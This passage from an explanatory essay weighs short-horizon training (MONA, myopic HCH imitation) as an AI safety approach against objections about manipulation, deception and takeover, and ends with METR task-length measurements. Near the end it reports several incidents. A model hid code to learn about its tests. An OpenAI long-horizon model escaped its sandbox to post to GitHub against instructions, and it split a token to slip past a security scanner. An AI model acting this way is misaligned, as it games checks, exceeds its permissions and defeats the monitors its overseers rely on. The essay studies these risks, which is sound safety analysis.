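Heath, an independent researcher, began with the camera game, replacing the exact approval with two small models trained on examples of play. One estimated the probability that an action was part of the intended behaviour, the other estimated the probability that it was part of a hack, and the difference between the two probabilities served as the approval. In the best run, the agent never hacked, but it behaved as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time.

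The lack of hacking in that run is weak evidence of safety, because the agent mostly failed to do anything useful. Heath trained his agents for 768 to 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and attributes the failures to too little training. He took his figures for the original contrast from the released data, not a new run, so they don't independently confirm it. His main contribution is software that lets others swap one kind of approval for another.

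### Costs and limits

Short-horizon training almost always earns less of the measured reward than ordinary training. This did no harm in the three main experiments, because the researchers had deliberately made the measured reward a poor guide to what they wanted. When the measured reward is accurate, though, earning less of it means performing worse. AlphaGo's move 37 in its second game against Lee Sedol baffled top players and later turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA could hardly have taught AlphaGo that move, because the overseers wouldn't have approved of a move whose value they couldn't see.

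Filan, who follows computer Go, thinks the example is less damaging than it sounds. Commentators found the move strange but didn't dismiss it, and Lee Sedol thought hard before he replied. Go programs have discovered other moves that look bad until about ten moves later. An overseer would find these harder to approve. Filan suggests training a Go program on the judgement of a good amateur to see how far it could surpass the amateur. Lindner likes the idea and expects MONA agents to exceed human ability in many fields without matching the best that ordinary training could achieve.

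Approval also takes effort to collect. MONA saves some computation because training doesn't have to trace rewards back through long episodes, but Lindner agrees that the effort of collecting approval probably outweighs this saving.

The method relies on other safeguards to prevent harm within a single step, so the length of a step is important. Lindner advises choosing the longest step in which the system could neither cause a catastrophe nor set up a plan that people couldn't undo. For a research agent, that might mean judging its approach after an hour of work instead of scoring its result after a day. Farquhar and colleagues warn that strongly superhuman systems may need very short steps, and that nobody knows how short.

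Even a perfectly trained MONA agent might carry out a multi-step hack. The training removes one incentive to do so, but an agent can have goals that its rewards never encouraged, and it can complete some of the preparatory steps by accident.

The experiments also used unrealistic tasks. The language-model tasks had two steps, the longer task was a board game, and the researchers designed each one to contain a hack. Lindner says the team had hoped to use more realistic coding tasks, but the models of the time explored too poorly for reinforcement learning to work on such tasks. He thinks this would be much easier now, and realistic demonstrations are the follow-up work he most wants to see. He would also like to know whether MONA can stop reasoning models from hiding information in the notes they write before they answer.

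### The case against short-horizon training

Before MONA, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued in 2020 that training of this kind makes oversight harder without making agents safer. His case runs roughly as follows:

1. Short-horizon training gives an agent no credit for later results, so the overseer has to predict them.
2. To produce an agent that is good at long tasks, those predictions have to be accurate.
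3. An agent trained on accurate predictions of long-term value learns the same behaviour as one trained on the long-term results.
4. Predictions detailed enough to be accurate also give the agent a way to manipulate the overseer.

The first premise is undisputed. On the second, Ngo compares judging each move in a game of Go with recording who won. Anyone can record the winner, but an overseer has to understand the game better than the agent does to approve the right moves. Similarly, if an agent sends an email, an ordinary trainer can wait for the reply before deciding whether to reward the agent, while a short-horizon trainer has to decide at once.

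Rohin Shah, later the senior researcher on MONA, replied that somebody has to make such predictions, since nobody can wait a hundred years to score an action. He would rather the overseer make them than an agent whose idea of a good result we can't trust. The overseer could also be more capable than the agent, for example a person working with many AI assistants. Such an overseer might be too slow to do the agent's job but still able to judge the agent's work.

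Ngo supports the third premise with some algebra. If M(s,a) is the approval for action a in state s, an ordinary agent will make the same choices if its reward is

R = M(s,a) − γ · max M(s′,a′),

where s′ is the next state and the maximum is over the actions available there. For example, suppose there are two days left and γ = 1. Repairs earn an approval of 4 today and running the machines earns 1. The best approval available tomorrow is 3 after repairs and 2 otherwise. The converted rewards for today are 4 − 3 = 1 for repairs and 1 − 2 = −1 for running the machines. On the last day, there is nothing to subtract. An ordinary agent therefore expects 1 + 3 = 4 from repairs and −1 + 2 = 1 from running the machines, exactly the original approvals.

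Ngo concludes that if every approval function has a matching reward function, the short horizon does not in itself change the behaviour that training favours. An agent benefits from planning ahead in both cases, because planning helps it work out which actions an accurate overseer will rate highly.

Shah accepted the algebra but disputed its importance. The converted reward is safe only because it contains the overseer's judgements, and designers don't normally write rewards that way. They write simple ones, such as a point for each berry collected, and small mistakes in these can favour disastrous plans. He thought small mistakes in approval were much less likely to do so. In one well-known case, an agent in a boat-racing game learned to circle and collect points instead of finishing the race. A person judging each action wouldn't have approved of the circling.

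Ngo answered that an overseer who approves of whatever leads to more berries will also approve of gaining power, since power leads to more berries. Shah replied that a person who saw the agent trying to take over the world for berries would disapprove. Ngo responded that a person setting rewards could also penalise this behaviour if they noticed it. Much of the remaining disagreement was about whether people can judge actions without estimating their consequences. Shah thought they often do, using habits and rules of thumb, while Ngo doubted that this would be enough to train an agent to find new strategies.

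### Manipulating the judge

Ngo's fourth premise poses the most serious problem for the safeguard, because it concerns the kind of scheme that MONA is supposed to prevent. He imagines an agent that writes a bestselling novel one paragraph at a time and plans to fill it with propaganda in favour of AI. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer predicts how the book will continue, reads the propaganda in the prediction, and is swayed by it. The overseer then approves the paragraph, so training reinforces the plan.

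An overseer who couldn't predict the book in that much detail would be safe from this propaganda. But Ngo thinks such an overseer couldn't train an agent to do complicated work either. To approve of the right bolts for a rocket months before launch, the overseer has to foresee what the rocket will need. He thinks predictions good enough for rockets would probably also be detailed enough to transmit manipulation.

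When Filan put the novel example to Lindner, they arrived at three cases. If the overseer doesn't foresee that an action will lead to a high reward, as with a scheme they don't understand, the action earns no approval. If the overseer foresees both the reward and the bad means of getting it, they disapprove. In the dangerous case, the overseer correctly predicts the good result but doesn't see that the agent will reach it by bad means.

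Lindner expects that case to be rare, because someone who can predict a result so well will usually see how it comes about. He concedes that it could arise in a prediction market, since traders are paid to predict the result and needn't explain it. Filan gives another example, in which the agent hands the work to a company or a program that reliably meets its targets, so the overseer can be confident of the result without knowing how it will be achieved. In the factory, an overseer might approve of the agent's sole control of the supplier accounts because similar changes have always sped up deliveries. Lindner says such an overseer has let the final result influence the approval, and that he has no general method for preventing this.

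Managers often approve of methods they don't understand because the results have been good. The reply that overseers won't approve an incomprehensible scheme therefore holds only if they refuse to approve anything they don't understand, even when they expect it to succeed. A short horizon doesn't enforce that rule, and following it would reduce performance further.

In 2020 Shah suggested that overseers could watch a whole episode and then approve or disapprove of each action. Ngo objected that if the agent's early actions led the overseer to admire the final state, the overseer would approve of all those actions, as in ordinary training. The later loan experiment supports Ngo on this point, because this kind of failure occurred when approval came from the decision that followed each summary. MONA forbids approval based on observed results.

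Ngo also considered agents that tamper with the training software. He agreed that a long-horizon agent would have more reason than a short-horizon one to look for chances to do this. But he thought an agent was very unlikely to discover such tampering by chance, so one that did it would already have wanted to. Developers would need to prevent that desire in some other way. He concluded that short-horizon supervision is best used to supplement mostly ordinary training.

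### Google DeepMind's wider approach

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out how Google DeepMind intends to prevent severe harm from very capable AI. Four of MONA's seven developers helped write it. It proposes two lines of defence against systems that knowingly defy their developers' intentions. The first is to train the system well, which depends on good oversight. The second is to use monitoring and restricted access to limit the damage if that training fails.

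The approach also includes "safer design patterns", along with interpretability research and uncertainty estimates, to strengthen both lines of defense. Limiting how far ahead a system plans fits this supporting role, since MONA needs good overseers to give approval and other safeguards to deal with harm within a step. Shah and colleagues expect that people won't be able to supervise systems more capable than themselves unaided, and plan to use AI to help. Lindner likewise imagines combining MONA with AI-assisted oversight, which could let developers use longer steps.

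Farquhar and colleagues also warn against using a monitor's verdicts as a training signal, because the system might learn to hide bad behaviour instead of avoiding it. They compare this to treating an infection with weak antibiotics, which favours the resistant bacteria. They think an agent under MONA is less likely to learn to hide things, because doing so wouldn't make its action look more useful to the overseer. But in 2025 they advised developers not to use MONA on the systems of the time, and to improve their monitoring first. They made an exception for developers who can't tolerate even rare hidden failures and don't trust their monitor to catch them all.

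## Whether short-horizon agents can do the work people want

Much of the work people want AI agents to do takes weeks or years. A company may want its factory to be profitable next year, and a laboratory may want a drug that will pass its trials. If a safeguard stops agents from working towards such results, their owners may abandon it, or keep it in name but add a terminal value or a share-price reward that makes distant results count again. MONA already loses some measured reward because of its short horizon, and an agent that can't make binding promises loses useful deals.

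People also want their agents to avoid causing harm in the distant future. Carlsmith points out that developers who train a model to be harmless want it to refuse to help build a bomb, even one that won't go off for ten years. They also don't want it to do a short task in a way that poisons the next century's drinking water. An agent that cares only about what happens in the next ten days has no reason of its own to avoid either outcome, so its overseers have to consider the long-term effects of its actions.

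### Short-term systems under human direction

In 2022, two computer scientists argued that people would lose little by using AI systems with only short-term goals. They imagined two competing firms, one with a human chief executive whose engineers and advisers were AIs, and the other run entirely by AI. They doubted that the all-AI firm would have a large advantage. If they are right, people with short-term AI to help them would be about as capable as an AI that pursued long-term goals against their wishes.

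Their idea of "short-term" is much broader than a ten-day window. It includes designing a bridge, writing software to a specification and choosing shares to hold for a week, because people can evaluate the product on its own merits. A long-term goal, such as maximising a country's output over a generation, requires planning on the scale of a world takeover.

Their first reason is that intelligence helps less with distant forecasts. Sophisticated weather models do much better than simple averages for a few days, but the advantage then fades. The computer scientists think business and politics are also too chaotic for elaborate long-term strategies to work well. They take Swedish army entrance tests as evidence that engineering, law and medicine demand more cognitive skill than running a company or holding political office.

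The second reason is that agents are harder to train on long tasks. Suppose an agent receives a reward only at the end of a task, and each step has a 1 per cent chance of leading to a dead end. About 37 per cent of attempts would get through 100 steps, but only about one in 23,000 would get through 1,000. The computer scientists therefore expected developers to train powerful systems on short-term objectives. By 2026, however, OpenAI had trained a model to work on its own for very long periods, so this obstacle has not confined developers to short tasks.

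They also argued that short-term training won't consistently produce a long-term goal unless that goal is connected to the training objective. For example, an AI that writes software might also write the tests for its own future work. They thought training wouldn't teach it to accept a low score for writing a faulty test in order to get high scores on later tasks, because training would maximise the reward for each task separately.

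They gave a similar example with GPT-3, a language model trained to predict the next token. If it wrote "blah" over and over, the first few repetitions would be poor predictions, but after about ten, another "blah" would be easy to predict. A model that maximised its total score over its own text might do this, accepting low scores at first for higher scores later, but GPT-3 doesn't. But Krueger and colleagues' learners did give up immediate reward when an outer loop selected among them, so the argument doesn't cover every selection process that developers might add.

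The most serious objection in the discussion of the essay is that training could give agents long-term goals anyway. One commenter described two ways this might happen. In the first, a network acquires a long-term goal by chance and behaves well so that training won't change that goal, as in the earlier button example. Many long-term goals would lead to good scores in this way, but very few short-term goals would, mainly the goal of scoring well. The commenter estimated a 25 per cent chance that this would become a serious problem soon enough to matter and would resist simple fixes.

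The second way begins with developers correcting a mistake. Suppose they reward an agent when its software appears to work, and it learns to hide error reports. If they find the reports a month later and train the agent not to hide them, it might learn to stop tampering, or it might learn to care about what its developers will find in a month. The commenter imagined that 95 per cent of AI systems have short-term goals and 5 per cent have long-term ones. If the 95 per cent keep tampering and getting caught, the developers will end up selecting the 5 per cent. The commenter's "wild" guess was that tampering of this kind had a 40 per cent chance of becoming a significant problem.

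One of the computer scientists replied that a misaligned AI would harm companies themselves, as dishonest accounting does, so they would take the problem seriously. He also argued that the essay needs only some powerful short-term systems to be available, so deception would have to arise almost every time to refute it. The commenter answered that people might not be able to tell which systems were deceptive, and that if the short-term systems tampered too much to be useful, people would choose the others because they seemed to work.

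Other commenters questioned the claim about forecasting. One noted that resources and technology can keep growing for a long time, so the future doesn't simply return to an average. An agent can expect more money and computing power to be useful in thirty years without knowing what the world will look like then. Another pointed out that even a modest advantage could decide which systems people use. If long-term goals improved an AI's capabilities as much as 50 per cent more computing power would, almost everyone might choose AI with long-term goals unless enough people agreed that it was dangerous.

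### A short-sighted imitator of a far-sighted process

Hubinger had proposed a different solution a year earlier in *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment* (evhub, 2021). He described an agent that cares only about its next action but can still do long-range work. Its goal might be to produce the same action as HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". HCH is an imaginary process in which a person answers questions with the help of many copies of themselves, each of whom can consult further copies in the same way.

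Hubinger wants an agent that imitates HCH because running HCH directly would take far too much computation. If HCH would start a ten-year research programme, the agent takes the first step. It may have to think about all ten years to work out what HCH would do, but it has no preference about what happens in them. It therefore has no reason to hide its intentions now to gain freedom later.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that this doesn't remove the danger. He thinks a useful AI would have to carry out a "pivotal act", one large enough to prevent anyone from building an AI that destroys the world. He and Hubinger discussed the example of designing microscopic machines whose effects unfold over hours and days. To Yudkowsky, a system that can do this is far-sighted because of the problem it solves, whatever its parts are like, just as a computer can model the future though its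 transistors don't. He endorsed another commenter's summary of his view that if an AI's plans succeed in bringing about specific distant results, the AI must have reasoned about distant results.

Hubinger agreed with that summary but said it didn't conflict with his proposal. He uses "myopia" to mean a limit on what the agent wants, and the agent can still think as far ahead as it needs to.

A commenter called dxu, arguing from Yudkowsky's position, replied that an accurate imitation of a process that sometimes deceives people will also deceive them. A less accurate imitation might not, but it would probably also lose the abilities that made the process worth imitating. On this view, deception and useful planning come from the same reasoning about consequences, so no simple restriction can remove the deception and keep the planning. Hubinger answered that developers should imitate a process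 that wouldn't deceive anyone. He thinks HCH is such a process but probably isn't capable enough, so he would give the agent a more powerful goal, such as finding the hypothesis that best combines HCH's initial judgement with the evidence.

Another commenter, Edouard Harris, restated the idea with a trustworthy man called Bob. If developers could run a copy of Bob's mind a million times faster, the copy would have a million years of thinking time each year. Yudkowsky replied that the first imitations of Bob would be imperfect, and would kill people if developers scaled them up to do vast amounts of work. He expected accurate copies to arrive only many years after some other AI had caused a disaster.

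Hubinger agreed that a model that merely behaves like Bob isn't safe, because its real goal might be a different one that produces the same behaviour. Ngo raised the related concern that a network trained to imitate HCH has to do long-term planning anyway, so it might adopt HCH's long-term goals. Hubinger conceded that imitation training would probably fail on its own. His plan is to inspect the network early in training, before it is capable of deception, and confirm that it has the right kind of short-sighted goal. Developers would then check that further training preserved that goal. He guessed that developing a way to inspect the network would be the hardest part.

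To make his case, Hubinger would need to show that developers can build a network whose only goal is to match an output, and can distinguish it from one whose goal is the result. He would also need a process for the network to imitate that is both honest and capable enough. Yudkowsky would need to show that a system can't reason well about distant results unless it has those results as goals or copies something that does. His claim that far-reaching plans require far-sighted reasoning isn't enough, since Hubinger accepts it. MONA's board-game agent gives Hubinger only limited support, because it relied on exactly calculated approval, which overseers can't produce for most real work.

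Even if the method worked, developers might not use it. Quintin Pope, another commenter, argued that the field adopts whatever gives the best results, and that even a small loss of capability could rule out voluntary adoption. Hubinger replied that in most practical uses, doing what users want is part of getting good results.

### Checking a plan one could not have written

Carlsmith gives Yudkowsky's objection some weight but thinks it overlooks the difference between producing a plan and checking one. Suppose you want to make a billion dollars legally and ethically by the end of next year but don't know how. An AI suggests a plan, then suggests further steps as circumstances change. It cares only about the reward you give it for each suggestion, and it isn't powerful enough to take control of that reward. If you can recognise a good next step, the AI's best strategy is to suggest steps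 that actually lead to a billion dollars. The AI can therefore help you with a year-long plan while caring only about its next reward.

Carlsmith thinks agents with short planning horizons could do much of the research needed to make AI safe. They could write papers, run short experiments and look for bugs in code, with people and other AI systems evaluating the results over fairly short periods.

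The method requires reliable overseers. If an overseer reviews one step a week for a year, judges each step correctly 99 per cent of the time, and makes mistakes independently, they have about a 59 per cent chance of making no mistakes all year. At 95 per cent accuracy, the chance falls to 7 per cent. The overseer can correct many mistakes later, but not those that let the AI do something irreversible.

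Some tasks may also be too hard for people to check, and Carlsmith mentions Yudkowsky's microscopic machines as a possible case. If the AI can persuade its overseers to approve plans that don't work, the plans may simply fail rather than lead to an AI takeover. But if overseers can't tell which plans are legal and ethical, they might approve one that involves seizing power, even though the AI has only short-term goals. Carlsmith also accepts that someone could fairly easily turn a short-term planner into a dangerous long-term agent. He thinks people may well train AI systems to have long-term goals anyway, because they could be more competitive.

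### How long a task AI agents can complete

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures how quickly AI agents are becoming able to do longer tasks, rating each task by how long it takes a human expert. An agent's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts it will succeed half the time. Most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity and can be scored automatically.

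A time horizon in this sense measures how difficult a task is, while a planning horizon is how far ahead outcomes still count toward the agent's objective. Suppose an agent takes ten hours and 600 steps to redesign a factory's software, a job that would take an engineer two weeks. If the agent cares only about approval for each step, its planning horizon is one step. Another agent might care about the company's profits in 2040 but fail at anything that takes a person more than ten minutes. The first agent is far better at long tasks, even though only the second has a long-range goal.

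METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because people could easily divide them up. A typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. Short-horizon agents could work through the maths problems one at a time, but to debug the system they would need notes from earlier steps or an overseer who remembered those steps.

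Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it was using. The set METR (2026) introduced in January has 228 tasks, but only 31 take a person 8 hours or longer. Estimates of how long people take are also uncertain. In March, METR (2026) suggested that correcting for this could reduce the 50 per cent horizons of the most capable models by about 30 per cent, which would turn 16 hours into about 11. It couldn't rule out anything from no reduction to a 60 per cent reduction.

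Cheating makes the measurements even harder. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same basic agent software. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests it had to pass. This resembles multi-step reward hacking, and it can happen well within a single task.

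In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). METR added much longer tasks and some that depend more on judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of the tasks they can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

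The models did worse on tasks that required judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. This fits the prediction in the 2022 essay that AI would be most useful for work people can evaluate on its own merits. It also shows a limit to Carlsmith's approach, since the models couldn't produce a good design even though people could recognise one.

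Agents also seem to do worse on companies' everyday work than on METR's tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often agents complete the company's own research tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, their success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses such figures to argue that METR's chart greatly overstates the length of real research tasks that AI can do.

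If agents fail at most tasks longer than a few hours, having a person review their work every few hours adds little delay, because someone has to check it anyway. But as agents become more reliable on longer tasks, these reviews will delay more work that would have succeeded without them, and companies will have a stronger incentive to drop them.

### A model trained for long tasks

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long-running tasks that the company made available to some staff. The model had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture about distances between points. It was also more persistent than earlier models, which usually stopped and reported back when they reached the limits of their sandbox, the restricted environment they were meant to stay in.

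In one test, the model had to find a faster way to train a small language model. OpenAI told it to post its results only on the company's internal Slack, but the public benchmark's instructions said to submit them to the code-sharing website GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then submitted its results to GitHub. Earlier models had given up on this part of the task.

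In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on. A security scanner blocked it after detecting an access token, which works like a password. The model split the token into two pieces, disguised them and rejoined them when the program ran, so the scanner never encountered the complete token. It told the user, and stated in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get around the scanner.

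OpenAI concluded that each step in a sequence can look acceptable even when nobody would approve the result. This is a problem for Carlsmith's approach if overseers judge each step separately. Re-planning didn't help, because the model used each new attempt to look for another way around the obstacle. A planning horizon of a few hours would not have ruled out the GitHub submission either, because the model took only an hour to make it possible.

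After finding a serious problem with a long-running model, OpenAI paused access to it and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can stop the model while a user checks its work. When OpenAI reran some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. It then restored limited access, having chosen to add monitoring rather than go back to shorter tasks.

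These incidents are some evidence that training for long tasks can make a model more persistent, but they don't show that it gives a model new long-term goals, because in both cases the model was trying to complete a task it had been given. OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training the new model to remember them kept its behaviour acceptable for longer, so some of the misbehaviour may have come from forgetting what users had asked for.

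Rohin Shah, who leads work on AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind, told the 80,000 Hours podcast in June 2026 that he expects developers to use reinforcement learning on tasks lasting a week, or perhaps a month at most. He thinks this would by default teach a model to seek a high score within that period, including by cheating, but wouldn't give it the much longer-range goals that would motivate a takeover. He knows of no argument that rules out such goals emerging from this training, so he considers them plausible but not the most likely result.

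Shah's view is a prediction, not an experimental result. His upper limit of a month is also close to what Carlsmith considers long enough for the most worrying kinds of power-seeking. OpenAI says that long-running models may act for days or weeks in use, but it doesn't say how long its training tasks lasted. It also didn't compare its model with an otherwise identical one trained only on short tasks, which would help separate the effect of training on longer tasks from other changes since earlier models.
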